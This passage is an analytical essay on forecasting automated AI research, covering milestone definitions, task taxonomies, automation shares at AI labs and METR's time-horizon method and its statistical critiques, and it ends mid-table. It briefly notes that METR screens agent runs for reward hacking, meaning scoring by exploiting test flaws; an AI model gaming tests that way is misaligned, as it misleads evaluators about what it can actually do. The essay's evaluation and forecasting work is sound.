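# How Uneven AI Performance Across Kinds of Work Should Shape Forecasts of Automated AI Research

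## What is being forecast, and the kinds of work it involves

An AI agent is a language model that has access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs in a loop so it can carry out a task over many steps. Given a bug report, an agent can read the code, try a change, run the tests, and repeat until they pass. AI companies now use agents to help build their next models. This work is called AI research and development (AI R&D), and it covers everything that makes AI models better, including writing code, collecting data, running experiments, maintaining large clusters of chips, and deciding what to study. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts research on safety and security as part of AI R&D, alongside research on capabilities.

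Forecasters care about AI R&D because of a possible feedback loop, in which AI does the work of improving AI and each better model speeds up further improvement. "Takeoff" refers both to the period in which AI speeds up its own development and to the pace at which capabilities then rise. It is unclear how strong the loop would be. Chan and colleagues point out that shortages of compute (the chip time used for training and experiments) and the difficulty of fitting AI into real workplaces could weaken it, though they find at least some speed-up plausible.

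Most of the evidence on what agents can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one task from the suite of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The task is to speed up a Python tool that replays old stock trades, without changing what the tool does, by writing custom code for graphics chips. METR timed hired programmers and found that this takes about eight hours. The task is well-specified, meaning that it is self-contained and has a clear goal and a quick check. A script can confirm that the tool runs faster and that its output is unchanged. Choosing a research question is a judgment task, because nobody has a quick or agreed way to check the choice.

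Agents have become very good at many well-specified software tasks, but this may imply less about the rest of AI research than one would hope, since results vary a great deal even inside one company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users).

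An average of figures like these can be badly misleading. For example, a hypothetical research team could get five experiments a week through each of four steps before it adopted agents.

| Step | Agent's success rate | Experiments a week before agents | Experiments a week with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code | 95% | 5 | 50 |
| Fix the bugs | 90% | 5 | 40 |
| Watch the runs | 85% | 5 | 30 |
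| Interpret the result and choose the next experiment | 10% | 5 | 6 |
| All four steps | 70% on average | 5 finished | 6 finished |

The agent's average score is 70%, but it would score 90% on a benchmark that left out the last step. The team finishes six experiments a week, only one more than before, because every experiment must go through the last step. An agent that scored 70% on all four steps would have the same average and would probably help the team far more.

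The table exaggerates the delay because real teams can adapt. People who no longer write code can move to interpreting results, and when code takes little effort to produce, a team can replace some careful thought with trial and error. But forecasts based on benchmarks may still overestimate the speedup, because the step that causes the delay is also the hardest to score automatically, so benchmark makers are most likely to leave it out.

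### Targets that forecasts confuse

People use phrases like "AI automates AI research" for several different events, and they often cite evidence about one as if it settled questions about another.

Automated coding is the milestone closest to what benchmarks measure. It means that agents write and debug essentially all of the code as well as the best engineers do, though people may still decide what code to write. *AI 2027*, a much-read scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, used "superhuman coders" as a milestone on the way to automated research. Its forecast for that milestone extended METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, argues that such measurements miss much of what research involves. Fine-tuning a small, old language model is very different from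 coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and with no clear criterion of success.

The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a later and much more demanding milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human team in the world without AI. This definition compares whole teams, so AI could be somewhat worse than people at interpreting results and still win the comparison by running a hundred times as many experiments. But it could not fail outright at any necessary kind of work, because no human would be left to do it.

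Companies' own milestones sound similar to SAR but are weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can finish clearly defined pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which it describes as working under human supervision. A system that still depends on people to set its priorities would fall short of SAR, however good its experiments were, so a forecaster who treats OpenAI's 2028 date as a date for SAR is forecasting a different milestone.

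Automating all expert work includes work far outside AI companies. Lifland and colleagues use the term Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work. A company could have SAR while its AI was still a poor trial lawyer. Some forecasters expect SAR to lead to TED-AI quickly, but that is a forecast about takeoff and needs its own argument.

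Another forecasting target is the rate of AI progress, which can rise while people still run everything. This is usually called acceleration, meaning how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. The main measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company that makes the Claude models. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the question and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other laboratories. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, but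 outsiders can do little to check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Acceleration is different from labor uplift, which is how many times more work people get done with AI than without it. The two numbers can differ by a lot because progress also depends on compute for experiments and training, which doesn't grow just because researchers work faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a labor uplift of perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty. So when researchers report in surveys that they get twice as much done with AI, the pace of progress has very likely not doubled.

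### A list of the work

Once the target is fixed, the forecaster first has to list the work needed to reach it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the simplest division, separating engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the model's training) from research. That division is adequate for conversation but too coarse for a forecast, since agents can do some engineering tasks nearly alone and fail at others.

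Economists who study automation usually turn to O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. For AI research it is not much help. The closest job in it is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task under that heading is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does all day. Epoch AI therefore drew up a list for AI R&D alone in June 2026. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the course of a research project:

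1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where resources should go.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training and evaluations, look after the hardware, and serve models to users.
5. Analyze experiments, models and other people's work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each category divides further. "Run", for example, has three parts: monitoring runs in progress, operating the hardware, and keeping the service that answers users' requests reliable. Monitoring includes tasks such as catching a problem in a training run as it emerges and restoring the run to normal.

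Research can be divided into tasks in many ways. Epoch uses a rule that is useful for forecasters, which is to split a task if two parts of it could plausibly become automated at very different times. It split the work most finely around research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort and compute, because people disagree most about when AI will have it. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Epoch considered sorting tasks by stage of model development instead, but decided against it partly because "writing code for experiments" would have appeared under every stage.

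Epoch's researchers also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. In September 2026 Anthropic applied the same scale to its own work and published the result in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The shares in the table come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), except for the level 3 range, which was calculated by subtraction.

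| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | People; AI adds nothing | Levels 0 to 2 together: under 10% |
| 1, marginal | People, with AI for the odd lookup or polish | |
| 2, assists | A person drives and reviews everything; AI speeds up parts | |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | About 64% to 74% |
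| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | About 26% |
| 5, autonomous | AI, with little or no human involvement | None |

OpenAI's disclosures about its own researchers can illustrate the scale. The ratings here are rough readings of the company's account, not scores from Epoch or OpenAI.

- Troubleshooting research infrastructure probably rates a 3 or a 4. Several teams that used to hold office hours for stuck colleagues saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.
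- Research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours look like a 3. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on them involved at least one human intervention.
- Setting research priorities is at most a 2, since people still do it, and people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

In Anthropic's data, the share of work that Claude led rose from below 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate this trend as one of several ways to estimate a date for SAR.

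IT之家 reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, of which 378 are categories at the finest level. Claude then examined how the company does each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A Claude model therefore graded Claude's share of the work, which is a reason to want an outside check. Such records are also more likely to capture work that leaves a written trace than thinking that nobody writes down, which is probably the least automated work.

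The jump may be partly an effect of the threshold. If most tasks were just short of level 4 in the spring, a modest improvement in the model would have brought many of them up to level 4 within the same few months, and the share would have jumped even though the model had improved only a little on each task. The curve could then flatten, because the remaining tasks were far below level 4 to begin with, or it could keep climbing. A forecaster can't tell which is more likely from the share alone, and would want to see how the ratings are spread within each level.

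The bottom row is empty because nothing that Anthropic measured in August was at level 5. SAR calls for something close to that level across all the necessary work. Growth at level 4 is evidence that people are handing tasks over to agents, but it is much weaker evidence about when they could stop supervising. That depends on how often an agent makes mistakes that go unnoticed and how much harm those mistakes do. Progress still sped up without level 5, since METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers the twelve months to October 2026, when people were still approving everything. Level 5 may therefore not matter very much yet for a forecast of acceleration, but it is the main consideration in a forecast of SAR.

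Epoch AI's researchers call the ratings quite subjective, and they raise a deeper problem with the list, which is that it describes how people do AI research. AI might not need to do every task on it (a team of agents may have no use for a memo of key takeaways). AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like current practice, and a list of human tasks would leave those out entirely. This is a real possibility, but it's hard to see what a forecaster could do about it today other than revise the list every few months.

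### What researchers expected in 2024

The idea that different parts of the work would fall to AI at different times is older than the present generation of agents. For Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, a researcher at Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and about which parts of it AI might take over. Their answers sorted the work like this:

| Kind of work | Expected difficulty of automating it | Reason |
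|---|---|---|
| Research directions and new ideas | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and novelty; takes little time but is crucial to a project |
| Detailed planning of experiments | Unclear | Disagreement over how formulaic it is |
| Prototype code | Easier | Coding assistants were likely to keep improving |
| Performance engineering (making code efficient or fit to run at large scale) | Unclear | Mixed opinions on AI's reasoning and reliability |
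| Debugging | Easier | A fix is easier to verify |
| Organizing training across many machines | Unclear | Many details are missing from the text that models learn from |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive, though it may need high reliability |
| Analyzing results | Harder | Deep reasoning in new situations, with high reliability |

All eight participants expected automation over the next five years to center on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analyzing results. They disagreed widely on the pace. Two predicted that within five years agents would turn a researcher's plain-language description into working code and experiments. Judging by how these two said they spent their time, that might cover half or more of their work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to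 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four fell in between.

Two years later, the optimists look more accurate about pace. OpenAI's "research intern" is most of what they described, three years early, though it still needs a lot of steering. The predicted order has also held up fairly well. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by Epoch's six categories and found that code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, both similar to tasks that Owen's interviewees had rated easier. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. The 75% failure rate on complex inference code also fits the predicted order, since the interviewees disagreed about that sort of performance engineering.

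This confirmation is weaker than it looks because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A good decision about what to study may take only a paragraph, while the code to test it takes thousands of lines, so planning would make up a small fraction of tokens even if agents did all of it. The sample of eight people is also small. Still, OpenAI reports separately that people continue to set its priorities, which supports the same conclusion.

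### Why some tasks go first

The reasons Owen's interviewees gave are more useful than their verdicts, because a forecaster can apply the reasons to tasks that nobody mentioned in 2024. Together with Epoch's complaints about benchmarks, these reasons suggest five features on which tasks differ.

Kinds of work differ in how easily their results can be checked. Once someone can reproduce a bug, they can test whether a fix removes it, so an agent that is wrong half the time is still useful. But a wrong interpretation of an experiment can look exactly like a right one. The agent itself then has to be reliable, and the person who checks its work may have to redo most of it.

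Kinds of work differ in how fast feedback comes. A test suite may return results in seconds, so an agent can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then so much else has changed that it is hard to tell which choice caused the result.

Fast feedback doesn't help if each attempt is expensive. A company can easily afford ten times as many attempts at fixing a bug, but no company can afford ten attempts at its largest training run. Owen's interviewees said the compute that agents would need for machine-learning experiments might hold back automation in practice.

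*How much context the task needs.* The trading tool task in METR's suite comes with everything a newcomer needs to start. Organizing a training run across thousands of chips draws on knowledge of one company's network, past failures and half-documented scripts, and little of that knowledge appears in the text models train on. An agent with access to the company's messages and code can pick up some of it, so this feature may change faster than the others.

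Kinds of work differ in how long the product must last. A prototype is needed only until the experiment ends. A long-lived system is software that many people must understand, change and keep running for years. It can pass every test at delivery and still be bad work if the next person cannot safely change it.

The five features often occur together, so "coding is easy, research is hard" works as a rough summary, but there are exceptions. Monitoring a training run is repetitive and gives feedback within minutes, yet a missed fault can waste a great deal of compute. Plenty of coding has slow feedback and produces code that stays in use for a long time. The relevance of a benchmark success to a forecast therefore depends on which of the five features the benchmark's tasks share with the work being forecast, and very little on whether those tasks are "software".

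### How to weigh the tasks

A list of rated tasks doesn't specify how much weight each task should get. Weighting all tasks equally is a poor method, because the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. If the list splits "write code" into ten tasks but keeps "choose a direction" as one, progress on coding will look like progress on nearly everything.

The natural fix is to weight tasks by hours, and Owen proposed measuring researchers' time in detail as a next step. Another option is to weight each task by how much of the company's chip time it commits. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track researchers' time, the distribution of compute, and the share of AI R&D spending that goes to capital rather than to people. The choice of weights can change the answer completely. Suppose that at another invented company, agents lead the first two kinds of work below and people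 do the other two.

| Kind of work | Share of researchers' hours | Share of compute that the work commits |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 60% | 10% |
| Monitoring runs | 20% | 25% |
| Analyzing results | 15% | 5% |
| Choosing what to scale up | 5% | 60% |

Agents lead 80% of this company's research by hours and 35% by compute. The share of hours is a fair guide to how much labor AI could replace, and the share of compute to how much of an expensive resource depends on AI's decisions. Forecasting faster progress requires knowing which work holds up the rest, and neither share shows that. If every project is waiting for the few people who choose what to scale up, speeding up the other work further will barely change how fast the company's models improve. One of Owen's participants stressed in 2024 that automating a task could have a much larger or smaller effect than its share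 of working hours would suggest.

Identifying the work that limits overall progress is harder than adding up hours, partly because the bottleneck changes as automation advances. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. In the invented company, once agents need no help with code and monitoring, the tasks that took the other 20% of the old hours make up all of the human work. The bottleneck may also be compute rather than a task. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025, but its supply of compute had also grown significantly. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as other limits are removed.

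Automation can also create new work that limits progress. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one, and that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Even among non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. Hardly anyone would have included reading agents' output in a list of research tasks in 2024, so a forecaster who still used that list would give this work zero weight.

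## Reading a time-horizon measurement

Once forecasters have a list of the work, they need evidence of how well agents do it. They most often use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A horizon of five hours seems easier to relate to real work than a benchmark score of 62%, but it depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and what curve it fitted to the results. A forecaster who doesn't know these choices will probably misread it.

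### From timed humans to a fitted curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks from RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering problems), HCAST (a wider mix of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks) and a set of shorter software tasks. METR designs the tasks to be well-specified, so each has written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that scores it.

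To time people on these tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long rather than the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

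Each agent then attempts every task in six independent runs, with a limit on tokens and time. METR's staff check the results for reward hacking, which means getting the score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores.

The last step turns roughly a thousand passes and failures into a curve. For each agent METR fits a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no result, with the logarithm of human time as the predictor:

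$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task and $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on tasks of that length. A stronger agent has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. At a 50% chance the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is $h_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Putting that back into the formula gives a version that is easier to use:

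$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \beta\log_2\frac{h_{50}}{t}$$

So each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by the same amount, $\beta$. This is a modelling convenience, and no theory of how agents fail requires it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The model rankings were similar under both curves, and the horizons were of the same order of magnitude, so the exact shape may not matter much near the middle of the curve.

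### A worked example: GPT-5

The two horizons that METR publishes for a model are enough to recover its whole curve. At an 80% chance of success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so

$$\beta = \frac{1.39}{\log_2(h_{50}/h_{80})}$$

METR first estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reproduces both figures from METR's evaluation report. The ratio of 137 minutes to 25 is 5.48, or 2.45 doublings, so $\beta$ is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.565. GPT-5's odds of success therefore fall by a factor of about 1.76 each time task length doubles.

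An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. The log-odds of success are −0.565 × 1.81, or −1.02, which makes the predicted success rate 26%. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

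The success rate falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of tasks three or four times longer than its horizon, and it should still fail about one in three tasks that take an hour. We may learn very little about an agent's horizon from a report that it finished a day-long job, since a model with a two-hour horizon will finish one fairly often.

A 99% horizon calculated from the same formula is close to meaningless. For GPT-5 it is about 29 seconds. Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author of the method, explained why in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). Measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

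Even the 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A curve with two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon. METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, which gives a $\beta$ of only 0.37. Its curve crosses GPT-5's at about five minutes, where both models should succeed 94% of the time. On one-minute tasks the formula favors GPT-5, the older and weaker model. (The two fits used different versions of the task suite, but it's hard to believe that this explains the whole crossing.)

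One fix is to give every model the same slope, which Alexander Barry tried in work for METR. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on 11 of 12 measures, a shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's separate slopes did. But with a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by a constant, so forecasters who treat the two trends as confirming each other are mostly counting the same evidence twice.

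### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours. The most common misreading is that the agent can work alone for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go where a person would work in steps. An agent with an eight-hour horizon could therefore never run for more than one or two hours.

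On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the other half.

This matters for anyone who plans to make up for failures by retrying. If each attempt were an independent coin flip, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. In six attempts, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on only about two thirds. But a company that learns which tasks belong to the reliable third can give those tasks to the model with some confidence, even though the average success rate for tasks of that length is 50%.

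METR's other results have the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often all of an agent's runs at a task ended the same way. If the runs were independent and succeeded at the rates given by the fitted curves, the runs would all succeed or all fail for about 60% of agent-task pairs, but this happened for 83%. Whatever makes a task hard for a given agent mostly stays the same from run to run, and the task's length captures only part of it.

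METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who already knows the code would often be faster, so the horizon probably overstates how much of that engineer's day an agent could replace. A set of short tasks also doesn't count as a long one. A thousand one-hour math problems are still one-hour tasks, because they could be divided among a thousand people. METR's idea of a long task is work like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

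### The trend and its versions

The main finding of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) is that the 50% horizons of models released over six years doubled about every seven months. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour but could reliably complete tasks of only a few minutes. METR offered this as an explanation of why models with superhuman scores on many benchmarks still did so little of people's daily work.

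By January 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the existing tasks to measure well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the models before 2023. For models since 2023 the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months, and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89.

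Part of this speed-up came from the change of tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, though the models themselves had not changed. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend steeper. METR believes the estimates shifted because the new tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty. It reasonably considers the new suite better overall, but the shift shows how much a trend can move when only the test changes.

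The larger suite also soon stopped being hard enough. On May 8, 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Locating a 50% point precisely requires many tasks that are too hard for the model, and the suite had few. Cotra (2026) had already described this problem for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had corrected a curve-fitting mistake two days before Cotra wrote, and its estimate was then about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

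In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these tasks should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and METR also added some judgment tasks, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

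| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
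| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026 suite) | 2026 | about a work week | |

As a rough check, 40 hours is 7.5 times Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, or 2.9 doublings. Those doublings took less than a year, so each took about four months or less. That is consistent with METR's figure, although the two horizons were measured on different task suites.

The choice between these doubling times has a large effect on forecasts. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, about 7 if it doubles every 4.3 months, and 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by November GPT-6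 Astra was at about the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast, so the long-run trend was too slow, even though it had looked like the safer choice.

### How well the numbers hold up

Time-horizon measurements depend on how long the tasks take humans, so a critic could start with those times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without treating them as exact. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone giving up after five hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. METR excludes such attempts, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%.

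People differ widely in how long they take over the same task. The largest shift in the reanalysis came from supposing that METR's recorded times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, which would move every horizon by a factor of about 2.3. Nobody has found that METR's times are off by that much. But the choice between timing a hired contractor and timing a top engineer at an AI company is a matter of convention, and Kwa agrees that the engineer would be faster. Under another convention, a 12-hour horizon could reasonably be 5 or 28 hours.

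The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This is because if every task is really half as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon halves, so the ratio between this year's model and last year's stays the same.

That protection fails if the error grows or shrinks with task length. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler raises and METR's published data can't rule out. The measured times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the rest, and true growth would be faster than it looks. The opposite bias is also possible. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and Faisal reports that the times in the November suite are mostly estimates. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that if METR systematically misjudged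 the length of its long tasks, it could also have misjudged the acceleration in 2025.

Suppose the measured horizon rises from 5 hours to 40 in 10.8 months, or three doublings of 3.6 months each. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are double the true values, the horizon at the end is really 20 hours and the doubling time is 5.4 months. If they are half the true values, the horizon is 80 hours and the doubling time is 2.7 months. The same error matters much less over the long record. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, which is more than 13 doublings, so one doubling too many or too few changes the slope by only about 8%. The long-run trend is therefore the best-supported number, but recent progress has been faster. The recent trend is probably closer to the current pace, though it depends more on guesses about how long the tasks would take people.

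Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so human time within that range is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gains are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

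The correction substantially changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era, but the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. A trend fitted from 2023 onward starts inside the flat stretch, so I'm somewhat suspicious of its exact slope.

The finding also bears on the newest results, because METR's November tasks include some longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep following the straight line for tasks that long, and it could flatten out again or climb steeply. If it flattens, a small improvement in a model could add weeks to its horizon. Checking the November tasks for a flat stretch would be more useful than estimating the doubling time more precisely.

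Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, takes the worry further by arguing that benchmark scores may only rank models, so that a higher score means a better model but nobody can say how many times better. If so, questions about whether progress is speeding up have no clear answer on a benchmark's own scale. This is a fair objection to saying that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable. It is a weaker objection to a forecast about the tasks themselves, because the length of job that agents can finish is of some interest whatever the right scale for capability is.

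### What a forecaster can still use

The growth rate over several years is the most dependable result. A rough estimate of a model's time horizon is also usable if doubling or halving it wouldn't change the conclusion. Small gaps between models aren't usable, and Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

A forecaster can also estimate when the horizon will reach a given length, and use the critiques to put a range on that date. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon would have to double 2.06 times to reach one working month, or 167 hours. The table shows how many months after November 2026 that would take at three doubling times, and how the result changes if the starting level is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3.

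| Doubling time | Start at 17 hours | Start at 40 hours | Start at 92 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 4.3 months | 14 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 23 months | 14 months | 6 months |

The dates run from February 2027 to October 2028. At the recent pace, an error of 2.3 times moves the date by only about four months, because it equals 1.2 doublings. The doubling time matters more the further away the target is. All nine dates are earlier than 2030, when METR's original trend line would have reached a working month.

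Much longer horizons are harder to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who gets none, and concludes that there is no right answer, because no task in the suite involves going back and forth with a person. The shape of the trend is also uncertain at such long horizons. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption about how quickly the doublings speed up can move the predicted date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

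A horizon can't be converted directly into a share of work automated or a gain in speed. An agent with twice the horizon may need half as many interventions, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Kwa would want to know how much time people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves, which METR's task results don't record. The dates in the table are also for well-specified software tasks, and other kinds of work can have horizons many times shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are more than 30 times shorter than estimates based on METR's chart.

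## Finding the work that benchmarks leave out

A time horizon applies only to the kinds of task in the benchmark that produced it. METR's benchmark is mostly programming and has nothing like planning a quarter's experiments, so the time horizons METR measures could rise for years while agents remained poor planners. Planning is a coverage gap, meaning a kind of work that matters to the forecast but is missing or rare in the benchmark. To find such gaps, a forecaster can compare the benchmark with a list of the kinds of work involved, such as the one Epoch AI drew up for AI R&D.

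### Auditing a benchmark

The first thing to audit is the sample of tasks in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR chose them to capture skills for research or software engineering, and they fall very unevenly across Epoch's six categories. The ratings below are rough estimates based on METR's descriptions of its suite before November 2026, and someone with the full task list could replace them with counts.

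| Category | Coverage in METR's suite | Likely reason for the gap |
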